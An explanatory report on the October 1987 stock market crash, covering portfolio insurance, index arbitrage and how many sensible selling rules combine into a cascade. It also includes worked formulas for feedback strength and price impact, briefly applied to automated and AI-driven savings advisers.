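# Cascades and tipping points in automated selling: the 1987 crash and the safety of algorithmic decision systems

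## What happened in October 1987, and the terms needed to follow it

An automated selling rule is an instruction to sell when a price, a loss or a measure of volatility crosses a set level. A program may carry it out, or people may follow it mechanically. A rule that is sensible for one investor can do harm when many investors use similar rules, because some investors' sales lower the price and the lower price triggers other investors' rules. The result can be a cascade, a series of automated responses in which the effects of earlier responses trigger later ones.

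The main historical case is the American stock market crash of October 1987. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, the most widely followed measure of American share prices, fell 508 points, or 22.6 percent. On the two worst days of the 1929 crash it fell 12.8 and 11.7 percent. President Reagan gave a task force under the banker Nicholas Brady sixty days to find out what had happened. The task force reconstructed the week largely from records of individual trades, and most of the figures below come from its report, usually known as the Brady Report (Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, 1988).

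The order of events is fairly settled, but the cause is disputed. In *Concerning the October Market Break* (Ruder, 1988), the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal stock market regulator, told the Senate that the agency's staff had found no single factor responsible. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) records that regulators also disagreed about the part automated selling had played.

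### Indexes, futures and options

A stock index is a single number that tracks the prices of a fixed group of shares. The Dow covers 30 large companies and the Standard & Poor's 500 (S&P 500) covers 500. An index uses the price at which each share last traded, which mattered a good deal on the Monday.

An index future is a contract on the level of an index at a set date. The buyer and seller agree on a level now, and when the contract ends, one pays the other the difference in cash, without trading any shares. The S&P 500 contract, which traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, was worth $500 for each index point, so someone who sold one contract at 300 gained 30 × $500, or $15,000, if the index finished at 270. A pension fund could therefore offset a fall in its shares by selling futures, without selling the shares themselves. Futures were also quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds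 of separate stocks.

The future and the shares are claims on nearly the same thing, so their prices should stay close, with the future normally a little higher. Traders keep them close through index arbitrage, which means buying the cheaper of the two and selling the more expensive one. If heavy selling in Chicago pushes the future below the index, arbitrageurs buy futures and sell the shares in New York until the gap closes. Their trades carry the selling pressure from Chicago to New York.

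A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price up to a set date. If a fund holds $100 million of shares and buys puts that let it sell them at 5 percent below the current price, the most it can lose before the puts expire is $5 million plus the cost of the puts. Whoever sold the puts must bear any further loss.

### Market makers, liquidity and feedback

A market maker stands ready to buy when others want to sell and to sell when others want to buy, using its own money and inventory of shares. On the New York Stock Exchange, each stock had one market maker, called the specialist, who had a duty to keep trading orderly in return for that monopoly. The Task Force estimated that the specialists' combined buying power on the Monday morning was no more than $3 billion. Shares worth just under $21 billion changed hands on the exchange that day.

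Liquidity is the amount that investors can sell quickly without moving the price much. Price impact is the change in price that a given amount of buying or selling causes, and it grows as liquidity shrinks. A modest amount of trading can change the value of a whole market, because the price of the latest trade sets the value of the shares that did not trade. By the Task Force's count, only 3 percent of publicly traded American shares changed hands during the October break, while the total value of all such shares fell by about $1 trillion. Bad news would have lowered prices somewhat even with little trading, so price impact does not account for the whole fall.

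In this report, a feedback loop is a chain in which a price fall causes selling and the selling causes a further price fall. It requires both price impact and investors who sell because the price has dropped.

### Portfolio insurance before the crash

Portfolio insurance created investors of that kind. It is a rule for selling stock or stock index futures as prices fall, to keep a portfolio above a chosen minimum value, and buying them back as prices rise. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, finance professors at Berkeley, worked out the method and in 1981 founded Leland O'Brien Rubinstein Associates (LOR) with John O'Brien, who had developed financial products for a brokerage firm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Leland O'Brien's Image Marred in 'Meltdown'* (1987), the firm's program was meant to limit losses to a preset level, usually 5 to 10 percent, while the client kept most of the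 gain from a rising market.

Puts would have served the same purpose, but they were expensive and not available for every stock. In *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, Constan, who was a junior member of the Brady staff, recalls the pitch that a pension fund could copy a put by trading according to a formula, and that the losses from selling low and buying back high would be less than the price of the put.

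Portfolio insurance copied the payoff of a put without a seller's promise to pay, so a fund using it depended on finding buyers as prices fell. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, wrote that all such programs relied on low trading costs and on prices that move without jumps.

Sales were slow at first. LOR started with a test portfolio of $500,000, and its first real clients, including Honeywell, each put in $10 million or less. Index futures arrived in 1982 and made the method cheaper to run. In March 1984 the building-materials company Manville placed its whole $350 million pension fund under the program, and other corporate pension funds followed. The Los Angeles Times reported that by 1987 LOR managed $6 billion directly and licensed its system to firms that managed another $24 billion. *The great crash* (Taylor, 1987) lists Wells Fargo, Bankers Trust and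 Morgan Guaranty among the other providers.

The Task Force estimated the total at $60 billion to $90 billion at the time of the crash, after more than fourfold growth during 1987. *Mark Rubinstein*, Leland's obituary of his partner for the University of California Academic Senate, gives a higher figure of $100 billion by the middle of that year. Even the lower figure was large for a single strategy, though Taylor estimated that it was only about 2 percent of the value of American stocks.

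The Task Force found that pension funds that adopted portfolio insurance also typically bought more shares in the rising market, because they thought they could sell quickly if prices fell sharply. On 12 October, a week before the crash, the Wall Street Journal reported critics' fears that the strategy "could snowball into a stunning rout for stocks" (quoted in Carlson).

### The falls before the weekend

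The Dow rose from 777 in August 1982 to a record close of 2,722 on 25 August 1987, by which time stocks were expensive compared with both company earnings and bonds. By the close on Tuesday 13 October, it had slipped to a little above 2,500. The table gives the Task Force's figures for the next five trading days. The percentage changes, and the closes for Thursday and Friday, are calculated from its point changes.

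| Day | Change in Dow (points) | Change (%) | Close | New York Stock Exchange volume (% of 1987 daily average) | S&P 500 futures volume (% of 1987 daily average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wed 14 Oct | −95 | −3.8 | 2,412 | 115 | 135 |
| Thu 15 Oct | −57 | −2.4 | 2,355 | 145 | 153 |
| Fri 16 Oct | −108 | −4.6 | 2,247 | 188 | 166 |
| Mon 19 Oct | −508 | −22.6 | 1,738 | 335 | 199 |
| Tue 20 Oct | +102 | +5.9 | 1,841 | 337 | 156 |

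Two pieces of news started Wednesday's decline. At 8:30 a.m. the government announced an August trade deficit of $15.7 billion, about $1.5 billion more than investors had expected. The dollar fell, and the yield on 30-year Treasury bonds rose above 10 percent for the first time in nearly two years, which made shares look like poor value compared with bonds. Investors also learned that morning that members of the House Ways and Means Committee were filing a bill to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Hopes of takeovers had helped lift the market, and the shares of likely targets dropped sharply.

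On Thursday the Dow was down only 4 points at 3:30 p.m., then lost another 53 in the last half hour, bewildering many investors. On Friday it fell 108 points, the largest one-day point loss up to that time, on volume of 338 million shares. The market had dropped about 10 percent in three days. The insurance programs had not finished the selling their formulas required, and some mutual funds (pooled funds whose customers can demand their money back at short notice) faced heavy withdrawals. Other traders could see that both groups would have to sell more, and some sold ahead of them.

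### Monday 19 October

Tokyo fell 2.5 percent before New York opened, and London was down 10 percent by midday local time. In New York, sell orders worth almost $500 million were already waiting in the exchange's Designated Order Turnaround (DOT) system. DOT sent orders electronically straight to the specialists' posts. Many specialists found so few buyers that they could not set an opening price. Trading in 187 stocks, 8 percent of those listed, did not start on time.

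The missing stocks included some of the biggest. Carlson, citing the SEC's study, notes that 95 stocks making up 30 percent of the S&P 500's value had not opened by 10:00, so the published index still included their Friday prices. The futures market had opened on time and sharply lower, so comparing futures prices with the index was misleading. For example, if every share was worth 10 percent less than on Friday, an index with 30 percent of its value stuck at Friday's prices would show a fall of only 7 percent, and a correctly priced future would look about 3 percent too cheap.

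Arbitrageurs acted on the apparent gap by placing orders to sell shares at whatever price the market offered, planning to buy futures afterwards. When the late stocks opened at much lower prices, the arbitrageurs discovered that they had sold for much less than they expected. From about 10:50 they rushed to buy futures to cover themselves. Futures prices jumped, and stocks rallied for about an hour.

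Renewed selling by portfolio insurers ended the rally. Between 11:40 and 2:00, the Dow fell from 2,140 to 1,950 and the futures fell 14.5 percent. By Carlson's account, news broke shortly after 1:00 that the SEC chairman had mentioned a possible brief halt in trading. Traders who feared that a closure would lock them into their positions reportedly sold more.

By then the exchange's machinery was failing. Brokers entered orders for 396 million shares into DOT that day, and at some posts the printers that put the orders on paper could not keep up. As a result, many orders went through at prices far from those their senders had seen. The economists Allan Kleidon and Robert Whaley traced delays of up to 75 minutes to queues at these printers, according to the Stanford News Service's *Gridlock on Wall Street*. Taylor reported that price information from completed trades was also late, at times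 by nearly two hours.

Index arbitrage depends on knowing both prices at once, and after about 2:00 many arbitrageurs stopped. A series of 13 large stock sales, which Financial History (2018) attributes to Wells Fargo Investment Advisors acting for the General Motors pension fund, ended at about the same time. With less selling through DOT, the Dow climbed back to 2,000 by 2:45. But the arbitrageurs had also been buying futures, and without them futures prices sank to 20 index points below stock prices. That gap made shares look expensive and scared off potential buyers. The Dow lost 11.2 percent in the final hour and closed at 1,738 on a record volume of 604 million shares. The S&P 500 future ended the day down 29 percent.

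The specialists as a group bought just under $486 million of stock that day, but in a sample of 50 large stocks that the Task Force examined, 30 percent of the specialists were net sellers.

### Tuesday 20 October

Before trading began on Tuesday, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, promised support. The Dow opened 12.1 percent higher, recovering most of what it had lost in Monday's final hour, but by noon it had fallen 11.4 percent, almost exactly to Monday's close. An investor who sold near Monday's close received 10 to 12 percent less than one who had sold an hour earlier or who waited until Tuesday morning. Swings this large and this quickly reversed are hard to explain by changes in what the companies were worth.

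Futures fell 27 percent between 10:00 and 12:15. At their lowest, they implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself was just above 1,700. Little arbitrage took place to close the gap, partly because the New York Stock Exchange had barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage on their own account.

Doubts about payment made matters worse. The Chicago exchange's clearinghouse, which collects money from the losers on futures contracts and pays it to the winners, was late in paying about $1.5 billion to two New York investment banks. False rumors that it might fail kept some buyers away. Trading in 175 New York stocks stopped at some point, and the main options and futures exchanges in Chicago suspended trading around midday. The Task Force judged that the financial system came closer to breakdown in those hours than it had on Monday.

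The market turned upward at about 2:00, as more and more large companies announced they would buy back their own shares. The Dow closed up 102 points at 1,841, and over the following sessions it settled between 1,900 and 2,000.

Results varied among insured investors. San Diego Gas & Electric lost 17 to 20 percent of a $350 million pension portfolio under an LOR program designed to limit losses to 5 percent, its treasurer told the Los Angeles Times. A $65 million mutual fund at the securities firm Kidder, Peabody also followed LOR's strategy, but it had moved entirely out of stocks on the Friday before the crash and was unharmed. Rubinstein, who had a business interest in portfolio insurance, wrote that most programs had met their minimum returns, although many had performed worse than expected.

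## Tracing how sensible selling rules become a common sell-off

The largest sellers on 19 October were following rules or plans that made sense for each of them. To find out whether such plans can turn into a common sell-off, an analyst can start by mapping the possible feedback loop. For each seller, the map records what triggers a sale, where the order goes, which seller's trigger the resulting price change affects next, and how long the step takes. If the arrows lead back to the first seller, there is a loop. Calculating the loop's strength is a separate step, but the map shows which quantities to measure.

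### How much one insured fund must sell

The simplest form of portfolio insurance needs one line of arithmetic. Perold and Sharpe (1988), in *Dynamic Strategies for Asset Allocation*, call it constant-proportion portfolio insurance:

stock held = multiplier × (portfolio value − floor)

The floor is the lowest value the owner will accept for the fund. The amount above it, the cushion, is what the owner can afford to lose. Suppose the owner wants the fund to stay at or above the floor even if stocks fall by a third before it can trade. The loss can't exceed the cushion, so the fund can hold stock worth up to three times the cushion, a multiplier of 3. In general, the floor holds as long as prices fall by no more than 1 ÷ multiplier between trades.

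A fund with $100 million, a floor of $80 million and a multiplier of 3 has a cushion of $20 million, so it holds $60 million of stock and $40 million of cash. If stock prices fall 10 percent, the stock is worth $54 million, the fund is worth $94 million, and the cushion shrinks to $14 million. The rule now allows only 3 × $14 million, or $42 million, of stock, so the fund must sell $12 million.

A general formula lies behind that figure. Every dollar lost on the stock takes a dollar off the cushion and therefore three dollars off the permitted holding. The price fall has already removed one of the three, and the fund has to sell the other two:

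sale = (multiplier − 1) × loss on the stock

Here that is 2 × $6 million. A fall of 1 percent would cost the fund $0.6 million and make it sell $1.2 million, or 2 percent of its stock. The table continues the example for two more falls, leaving out interest on the cash.

| | Stock before sale ($m) | Cash before sale ($m) | Portfolio ($m) | Cushion ($m) | Stock allowed ($m) | Sale ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
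| Start | 60.0 | 40.0 | 100.0 | 20.0 | 60.0 | 0 |
| After a 10% fall | 54.0 | 40.0 | 94.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 12.0 |
| After a second 10% fall | 37.8 | 52.0 | 89.8 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 8.4 |
| After a third 10% fall | 26.5 | 60.4 | 86.9 | 6.9 | 20.6 | 5.9 |

The dollar amounts shrink because the fund has less stock left, but each sale is still a fifth of what it held before that fall. Delay makes the next order bigger. If the fund missed its first sale, it would have to sell $22.8 million after the second fall instead of $8.4 million, all of it at the lower price. If prices instead returned to their starting level after the first sale, the fund would have only $98.7 million, because it sold low and missed part of the recovery.

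That $1.3 million corresponds to the price of a put option. An investor who owns both stock and a put loses less and less on each further fall, because the put gains value as the stock loses it. To copy this by trading, a fund holds just enough stock to match the pair's gain or loss on the next small price move, then recalculates. The required amount of stock falls as prices fall, so the fund sells. The first programs, which were option-based, calculated this amount with the Black-Scholes formula, the standard method of pricing options. The amount also depended on volatility and the time left before a set end date. Perold and Sharpe describe such a program as a constant-proportion rule whose multiplier keeps changing.

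The fixed multiplier of 3 is a reasonable approximation for 1987. Leland, the co-founder of LOR, wrote in *Leverage, Forced Asset Sales, and Market Stability*, a 2011 Foresight review for the British government, that a 1 percent fall commonly called for a 2 percent sale. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms likewise put the typical sale at more than 20 percent for a 10 percent fall. Some clients were far from typical, including one whose adviser told it over the weekend before the crash to sell 70 percent of its remaining stock on the Monday.

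### From Chicago to New York

Suppose the S&P 500 has fallen from 300 to 270, so one futures contract now covers $135,000 of stock. To shed $12 million of exposure, the fund's manager sells 89 contracts in Chicago. Carlson notes that insurers ran their models only periodically and traded in batches, so the order arrives some time after the price fall that caused it. The manager may have to sell futures rather than stock, because the clients of several large providers had authorized those providers to trade only futures.

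The first buyers are likely to be the market makers on the Chicago floor, known as locals, who expect to resell quickly and end the day with small positions. From 14 to 16 October, portfolio insurers sold about $3.6 billion of futures. By the Task Force's count, locals bought only 235 more contracts than they sold in those three days, a net purchase of about $34 million. The futures price therefore has to fall until someone else will buy.

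Suppose the futures price falls to 267 while the index is still at 270. An index arbitrageur buys the 89 contracts and sells shares of about the same value on the New York Stock Exchange, for a gain of 3 points × $500 × 89, or about $133,000 before costs. The arbitrageur has no more exposure to the market than before, but the pension fund's order has led to the sale of hundreds of different stocks, which lowers the value of every other insured fund.

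The link is clearest at midday on Wednesday 14 October. Between 12:15 and 1:15, while insurers were selling futures, arbitrageurs sold $300 million of stock, almost a quarter of New York volume, and the Dow fell 45 points. Over the whole of Monday 19 October, arbitrage made up only about 9 percent of New York volume, according to *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*. The Task Force bases its argument more on timing than on totals, since bursts of arbitrage coincided with sharp moves in stock prices. Bad news reaching both markets at once could produce the same pattern, which is one reason the cause is still disputed.

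Selling pressure also reached New York by two other routes. When futures became very cheap on Monday, the insurers who had permission to sell shares sold them directly. They accounted for most of the $2.3 billion of shares that institutions sold in whole baskets without buying futures in return, compared with $1.7 billion sold through arbitrage. Some investors who would otherwise have bought shares also bought the cheaper futures instead, though the Task Force could not determine how much.

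### Strained buyers, late prices and traders who sold first

In New York, the order reaches the specialists. A specialist who buys in a falling market holds more stock as its value drops, and has less money for the next purchase. The specialists finished Monday holding more than $1 billion of shares, and on Tuesday, as a group, they sold over $450 million. The map should therefore include market makers as well, with losses or inventory near the limit of their capital as their trigger. Once a market maker stops buying, a sell order of the same size pushes the price down further.

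Payment rules drained money from the same firms. Futures traders put up a deposit, called margin, and have to add to it when their positions lose value. Chicago's futures clearinghouse demanded $1.6 billion from losing members on Monday and did not pay the winners until Tuesday. The options clearinghouse worked the same way, so a firm with a loss on options and an equal gain on futures had to pay its loss at once and wait for its gain. On Tuesday some market makers cut back because they feared their banks would withdraw credit.

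Late information disturbed the loop at a different point, the arbitrageur's trigger. That trigger is the difference between two prices, so if one price is old, it can fire when no real gap exists, as it did at Monday's opening. In its *Final Report* (1988), the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's committee of inquiry found similar distortions at several other times on the two days and traced them to trading delays, reporting lags and the efforts of some specialists to fill in large gaps between successive prices.

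Other traders could estimate much of the insurers' selling in advance. A thousand funds like the one in the example would hold $60 billion of stock, the Task Force's lower estimate for all insured portfolios, and after a 10 percent fall they would have to sell $12 billion. By the same arithmetic, the Task Force estimated that insurers should have sold $12 billion by Friday's close, but they had sold less than $4 billion. A trader who understood the formula could sell on Friday, wait for insurers to sell the remaining $8 billion or more, and buy back at a lower price. That Friday, trading-oriented institutions sold $1.4 billion of stock and bought $1.1 billion. Their net sales lowered prices before the insurers' orders arrived, which increased the amount the insurers had to sell.

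Put together, the main links look like this:

| Seller | Trigger | Where the order goes | What it affects next | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio insurer | Portfolio value falls toward the floor | Mostly futures in Chicago | Gap between futures and stocks | Until the next model run; some orders waited over the weekend |
| Index arbitrageur | Futures fall below stocks by more than trading costs | Buys futures, sells stocks in New York | Stock prices and specialists' inventories | Normally minutes; over an hour at times on Monday |
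| Specialist | Losses or inventory approach the limit of its capital | Stops buying, or sells stock in New York | Price impact of everyone else's orders | Hours |
| Mutual fund | Customers withdraw money | Stocks in New York | Value of insured portfolios | Often the next trading day |
| Futures or options customer | Broker demands more margin | Closes the position | Futures and options prices | As little as an hour |
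| Trader selling ahead | Expects insurers and mutual funds to sell | Futures or stocks | Value of insured portfolios | Sells before the orders it expects |

*Stock Market Crashes* (1993), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, calls this account of the crash the Cascade Theory and describes it as perhaps the most widely held view.

### Why the plans could not all work

The plan was sound for a single fund. A sale of $12 million barely affects the price in a market that trades billions of dollars a day, so the manager can treat the price as given. But when a thousand managers sell together on that assumption, their orders lower the price.

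Some investors buy when prices fall. Perold and Sharpe give the example of a fund that always keeps 60 percent of its money in stock. With $100 million, it starts with $60 million of stock, the same as the insured fund. After stock prices fall 10 percent, it has $54 million of stock in a $94 million portfolio, and it buys $2.4 million more to get back to 60 percent. It would take five such funds to buy the stock that one insured fund sells.

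Perold and Sharpe point out that insurance by trading becomes more expensive as more people use it, and that only buying and holding could suit every investor at once. They also expected some self-correction. If too many funds sell as prices fall, their buyers earn good returns, and over time more investors will choose to buy. But that shift takes far longer than the four trading days in October when the insurers needed buyers. Investors looking for cheap shares were the most likely to step in, but they also needed time to gather information and value the shares.

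The Task Force thought the insurers had made a more specific mistake. They accepted that nobody could sell huge amounts on the stock exchange quickly without moving the price, but they believed that the futures market offered a separate supply of buyers. The two markets actually drew on much the same pool of money, because an arbitrageur who bought futures in Chicago needed somebody to buy shares in New York.

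Others were relying on that pool of money too. Mutual funds needed it to meet withdrawals. Some specialists hedged their inventories by trading futures, as did market makers in index options. Each plan could work if the others did not need the money at the same time. The Task Force called the result an "illusion of liquidity". The market looked deep because, on ordinary days, only a few participants wanted to sell a lot at once.

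Better information might not have solved the problem. A fund that learned on Friday that all the others were about to sell would have had a good reason to sell first, because holding back would have put its own floor at risk while supporting the price for everyone else.

In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford treat the crash as the prime example of a wider problem with financial models. When traders use a model to offset risk, their trades can change the market so much that prices no longer behave as the model assumes. Portfolio insurance relied on prices moving without jumps, and its heavy use made jumps more likely.

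### Same rule, same trigger, same holdings

Different causes can lead investors who have never spoken to one another to sell at the same time, and an analyst has to look for each cause in a different place.

Funds with separate owners may follow the same rule, as they did when their managers licensed LOR's system. Other sellers may follow it under another name. To protect itself, a bank that sells put options has to sell stock or futures as prices fall, much as an insured fund does. Leland, in his review for Foresight, observes that pension and mutual funds have mostly given up this kind of trading since 1987, but that investment products with guaranteed minimums often rely on puts bought from banks. The banks then do the selling, which a count of funds that call themselves insured would leave out.

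The same event can trigger sales under different rules. Before the crash of 1929, investors could buy stock with 10 percent of their own money and borrow the rest. Suppose an investor holds $100 of stock, $90 of it bought on credit, and the broker requires the investor's own share to stay at 10 percent or more. After a 5 percent fall, the stock is worth $95 and the investor's share is $5, which supports only $50 of stock, so the investor must add cash or sell $45 worth. This is the earlier sale formula with a multiplier of 10, although the investor never chose a selling strategy. In ten days from late October 1929, loans from brokers fell from $8.5 billion to $5.5 billion. Banks' capital requirements can have a similar effect, as can limits on value at risk, an estimate of how much a firm could plausibly lose over a set period. An analyst can find rules that would cause sales at the same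 time by listing everyone's thresholds and checking which ones a single price move would cross.

Investors who hold the same assets can end up selling together even when their rules and triggers have nothing in common. Before 1998, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had over $124 billion of assets and only $4.7 billion of its own capital, spread over many trades that seemed unrelated. Other firms had copied its positions. When Russia defaulted on its debt that year, losses forced the fund and its imitators to sell the same assets, and prices that had rarely moved together fell together. An observer would have had to compare the firms' portfolios, not just their selling rules, to have a chance of seeing the danger.

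The insured funds of 1987 used related formulas and reacted to the same fall in the market. Because they sold index futures, they were in effect selling the same 500 stocks, whatever shares they owned.

### What a map can leave out

Investors who follow the rule on their own, without a formula or a provider, are the hardest sellers to find. *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions as Factors* (Shiller, 1988) reports a survey of investors taken just after the crash. Among institutions, 5.5 percent said they used portfolio insurance, but 10.2 percent had a stop-loss policy, a plan to sell once losses reached a set size. So did 10.1 percent of wealthy individuals. The survey counted investors, not dollars, so it cannot show how much they sold, but it suggests that formal insurance programs held only part of the money under such rules. Shiller argued that portfolio insurance was largely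 a professional version of an old habit, and that many of its users might have sold in a falling market anyway.

Links can also break under load, which changes the map during the event. When order delays and then the exchange's restrictions cut off index arbitrage, insurers who could sell only futures kept selling them at very low prices. Many institutions that owned stocks had no authority to buy futures, however cheap. For each link, the analyst should therefore ask what the people at either end will do if it fails.

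One market can also push down another without any orders passing between them. On Tuesday, the very low futures price acted as a "billboard", the Task Force's term for a public signal that stocks had further to fall, and deterred buyers in New York. After Chicago suspended futures trading at 12:15, the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. Futures trading resumed just after 1:00, and the Dow lost almost 100 points in the next half hour. But the suspension had also stopped most portfolio insurers from selling, and companies were announcing purchases of their own shares around the same time, so we can't tell how much of the Dow's movement was due to the signal.

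Finally, people may not carry out the rule as written. According to Leland's review for Foresight, insurers wanted to sell almost three times as much on the Monday as they did. LOR's trader said at one point that placing every order the program required would send the futures market to zero, and was advised to hold back. LOR was large enough to see the effect of its own orders, but the manager of a single $100 million fund could not see the effect of theirs.

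## Calculating whether a round of selling dies out or grows

The loop gain, usually written κ (the Greek letter kappa), measures the strength of a feedback loop. It is how much further the price falls because of the selling triggered by a one-unit fall. If a 1 percent fall makes investors sell enough to lower the price by another 0.5 percent, κ is 0.5. Each round of selling lowers the price by less than the previous round if κ is below one, and by more if κ is above one.

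### Adding up the rounds

Suppose bad news lowers stock prices by 1 percent and κ is 0.5. The first round of automated selling takes off another 0.5 percent, that fall sets off a second round worth 0.25 percent, and so on. In units of the initial fall, the total is

1 + κ + κ² + κ³ + …

Call this sum S. Multiplying every term by κ gives the same series without its first term, so κS = S − 1. Solving for S gives 1 ÷ (1 − κ), and therefore

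total fall = initial fall ÷ (1 − κ)

The formula works only when κ is below one; otherwise the rounds never shrink and the sum has no limit. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that manage people's savings and checks it by adding up the rounds on a computer. The table applies the formula to an initial fall of 1 percent.

| κ | First three rounds of selling (%) | Total fall (%) | Rounds until 90% of the total has happened |
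|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20, 0.04, 0.01 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 | 20 | 44 |

The total fall grows slowly at first as κ increases, then very steeply as κ approaches 1. An error of 0.05 in κ hardly matters when κ is about 0.2, but going from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the total from 10 to 20 times the first fall. A market near the threshold also takes many more rounds to settle, so prices may still be falling long after the news that started the decline.

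The formula gives only the average amount of selling that a fall sets off, and the actual amount varies by chance. Bouchaud (2024), in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance*, illustrates this with sand. If each rolling grain dislodges 0.95 others on average (κ = 0.95), the average avalanche has 20 grains. Most avalanches are much smaller, but a few run to hundreds of grains, because the size at which avalanches become rare grows roughly as 1 ÷ (1 − κ)², which is 400 here. A series of small price falls that died out is therefore weak evidence that κ is low.

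### From one fund's rule to the whole market

An analyst can calculate κ from three quantities:

κ = share of the market under the rule × percentage of its stock that the rule sells per 1 percent fall × percentage price fall per 1 percent of the market sold

The typical insurance program of 1987 sold about 2 percent of its stock for each 1 percent fall in the market. Suppose insured funds hold 5 percent of the market, and selling 0.1 percent of the market lowers the price by 0.5 percent. After a 1 percent fall, the funds sell 2 percent of their holdings, or 0.1 percent of the market. The price drops by another 0.5 percent, so κ is 0.5 and the total fall eventually approaches 2 percent.

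If insured funds grow to 10 percent of the market, the same 1 percent fall makes them sell 0.2 percent of the market, which lowers the price by another 1 percent, so κ reaches one. It also reaches one if the funds stay at 5 percent but liquidity halves, because selling 0.1 percent of the market then lowers the price by 1 percent instead of 0.5. The funds' share of the market usually changes over months, and a regulator can track it by asking providers how much money they manage, but liquidity can halve within hours with no change in any fund's rule or size.

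A small market share therefore does not guarantee that a round of selling will die out. Taylor's estimate of the share in 1987, about 2 percent of the value of American stocks, would give a κ of 0.2 at the liquidity assumed here, but κ would reach one if liquidity fell to a fifth of that level.

The analyst should count only what the funds sell. With a multiplier of 3, they sell two dollars of stock for each dollar lost. Kohli warns that using the full multiplier overstates the gain. Here, that mistake would raise κ from 0.5 to 0.75 and the predicted total from 2 to 4 percent.

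Price impact is the hardest of the three quantities to estimate. Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, review estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more. Many economists have held that selling 1 percent of a company's shares lowers the price by no more than 1 percent, which would make κ only 0.1 in the example. A formula common among professional traders implies that selling just 0.1 percent of a typical stock's shares lowers the price by about 1 percent, so the first round of selling would lower the price by as much as the fall that set it off. Kyle and Obizhaeva argue that both figures are too low for the market as a whole. An analyst could therefore judge the same funds, following the same rule, to be harmless or dangerous depending on which estimate of price impact they use.

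### When impact is not proportional to the amount sold

The calculation so far assumes linear impact, meaning that twice the selling causes twice the fall. The traders' formula that Kyle and Obizhaeva describe uses a square root instead:

price fall = daily volatility × √(amount sold ÷ normal daily volume)

For a stock that typically moves 2 percent a day, selling a quarter of a day's volume lowers the price by 2 × √0.25, or 1 percent. Selling a full day's volume, four times as much, lowers it by only 2 percent. Each extra share sold lowers the price by less than the one before, so a cascade weakens as it grows.

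Under the square-root assumption, the price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold. To allow a comparison with the other assumption, selling 0.1 percent of the market still lowers the price by 0.5 percent, as in the example. The total fall x then equals the initial fall plus the impact of all the selling that x triggers. If insured funds make up 5 percent of the market, x = initial fall + 0.5 × √x, with both falls in percent.

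| Case | Total after a 1% fall, linear | Total after a 1% fall, square root | Total after a 10% fall, linear | Total after a 10% fall, square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the market insured | 2% | 1.6% | 20% | 11.7% |
| 10% insured | No limit | 2.0% | No limit | 12.5% |
| 5% insured, liquidity halved | No limit | 2.6% | No limit | 13.7% |

The square-root formula predicts a moderate fall in cases where the linear formula predicts a fall without limit. Under the square-root formula, a loss of liquidity is also more dangerous than wider adoption of automated selling, because halving liquidity doubles the price impact, while doubling the selling multiplies it by only about 1.4. The formula is unreliable for very small sales, where it gives an unrealistically large impact per share.

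Even with linear impact, the cascade must end, because the funds can sell only the stock they own. In the example, funds that own 5 percent of the market could lower prices by at most 25 percent before running out.

Under the square-root formula, volatility also strengthens a cascade. Price impact rises in proportion to volatility, and falling markets are usually volatile. If daily volatility doubles from 2 to 4 percent, a sale that would have lowered the price by 1 percent lowers it by 2 percent. Kohli concludes that the gain falls as unabsorbed sales accumulate and rises with volatility. Which effect is stronger may change during a single day.

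### Delays and buyers

If impact is linear and permanent, selling slowly makes the total fall take longer but doesn't reduce it. But prices usually recover partly after a large sale, as new buyers arrive. If the market recovers 5 percent of an impact each day, the rate Kohli assumes, spreading a sale evenly over ten days reduces the maximum fall by about a fifth.

The crash of 1929 fits this pattern. Investors had bought stock on credit, and lenders and brokers spread the forced sales of that stock over several weeks. Many investors had kept money ready to buy when those sales came. Prices fell 25 percent, less than the 46 percent that Kyle and Obizhaeva's formula predicted. But delay helps only if buyers use the time. In October 1987, the insurers' unfinished orders piled up over a weekend, and other traders sold ahead of them.

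Investors who buy when prices fall reduce κ. A fund that always keeps 60 percent of its money in stock buys about 0.4 percent of its holding for each 1 percent fall. If such funds own 10 percent of the market, they buy 0.04 percent of the market while the insured funds sell 0.1 percent. Net sales drop to 0.06 percent, κ falls from 0.5 to 0.3, and an initial 1 percent fall grows to a total of 1.4 percent instead of 2 percent.

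These purchases count only if they arrive in time. If the balanced funds adjust their holdings once a month, κ is still 0.5 for the first day of a sell-off. The analyst should therefore calculate κ for a stated period, such as an hour or a day, and include only the buyers and sellers who act within it. The analyst may also count buyers twice, because estimates of price impact from past trades already reflect the buyers who normally step in.

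### Estimating κ from orders and prices

When the rules are unknown, an analyst can try to estimate κ from their effects. Kohli proposes two regressions, which measure how much one quantity changes on average when another does. The first relates each day's market return to the automated funds' net purchases or sales that day, and its slope estimates the price impact. The second relates those trades to the previous day's return, and its slope estimates the funds' reaction to a price change. κ is the product of the two slopes. If selling 1 percent of the market goes with a 5 percent fall, and a 1 percent fall leads to sales of 0.1 percent of the market the next day, κ is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

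Both slopes can be wrong. Bad news may lower prices and prompt the funds to sell on the same day, and the first regression then counts a fall caused by the news as an effect of the funds' selling. The second regression misses any fund that reacts within the day, as many portfolio insurers did in 1987. The analyst also needs to know which trades came from automated funds, which outsiders seldom know. In Kohli's own simulated markets, adding this estimate of κ to an index of fragility did not improve the index's forecasts.

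### Estimating feedback from the timing of price changes

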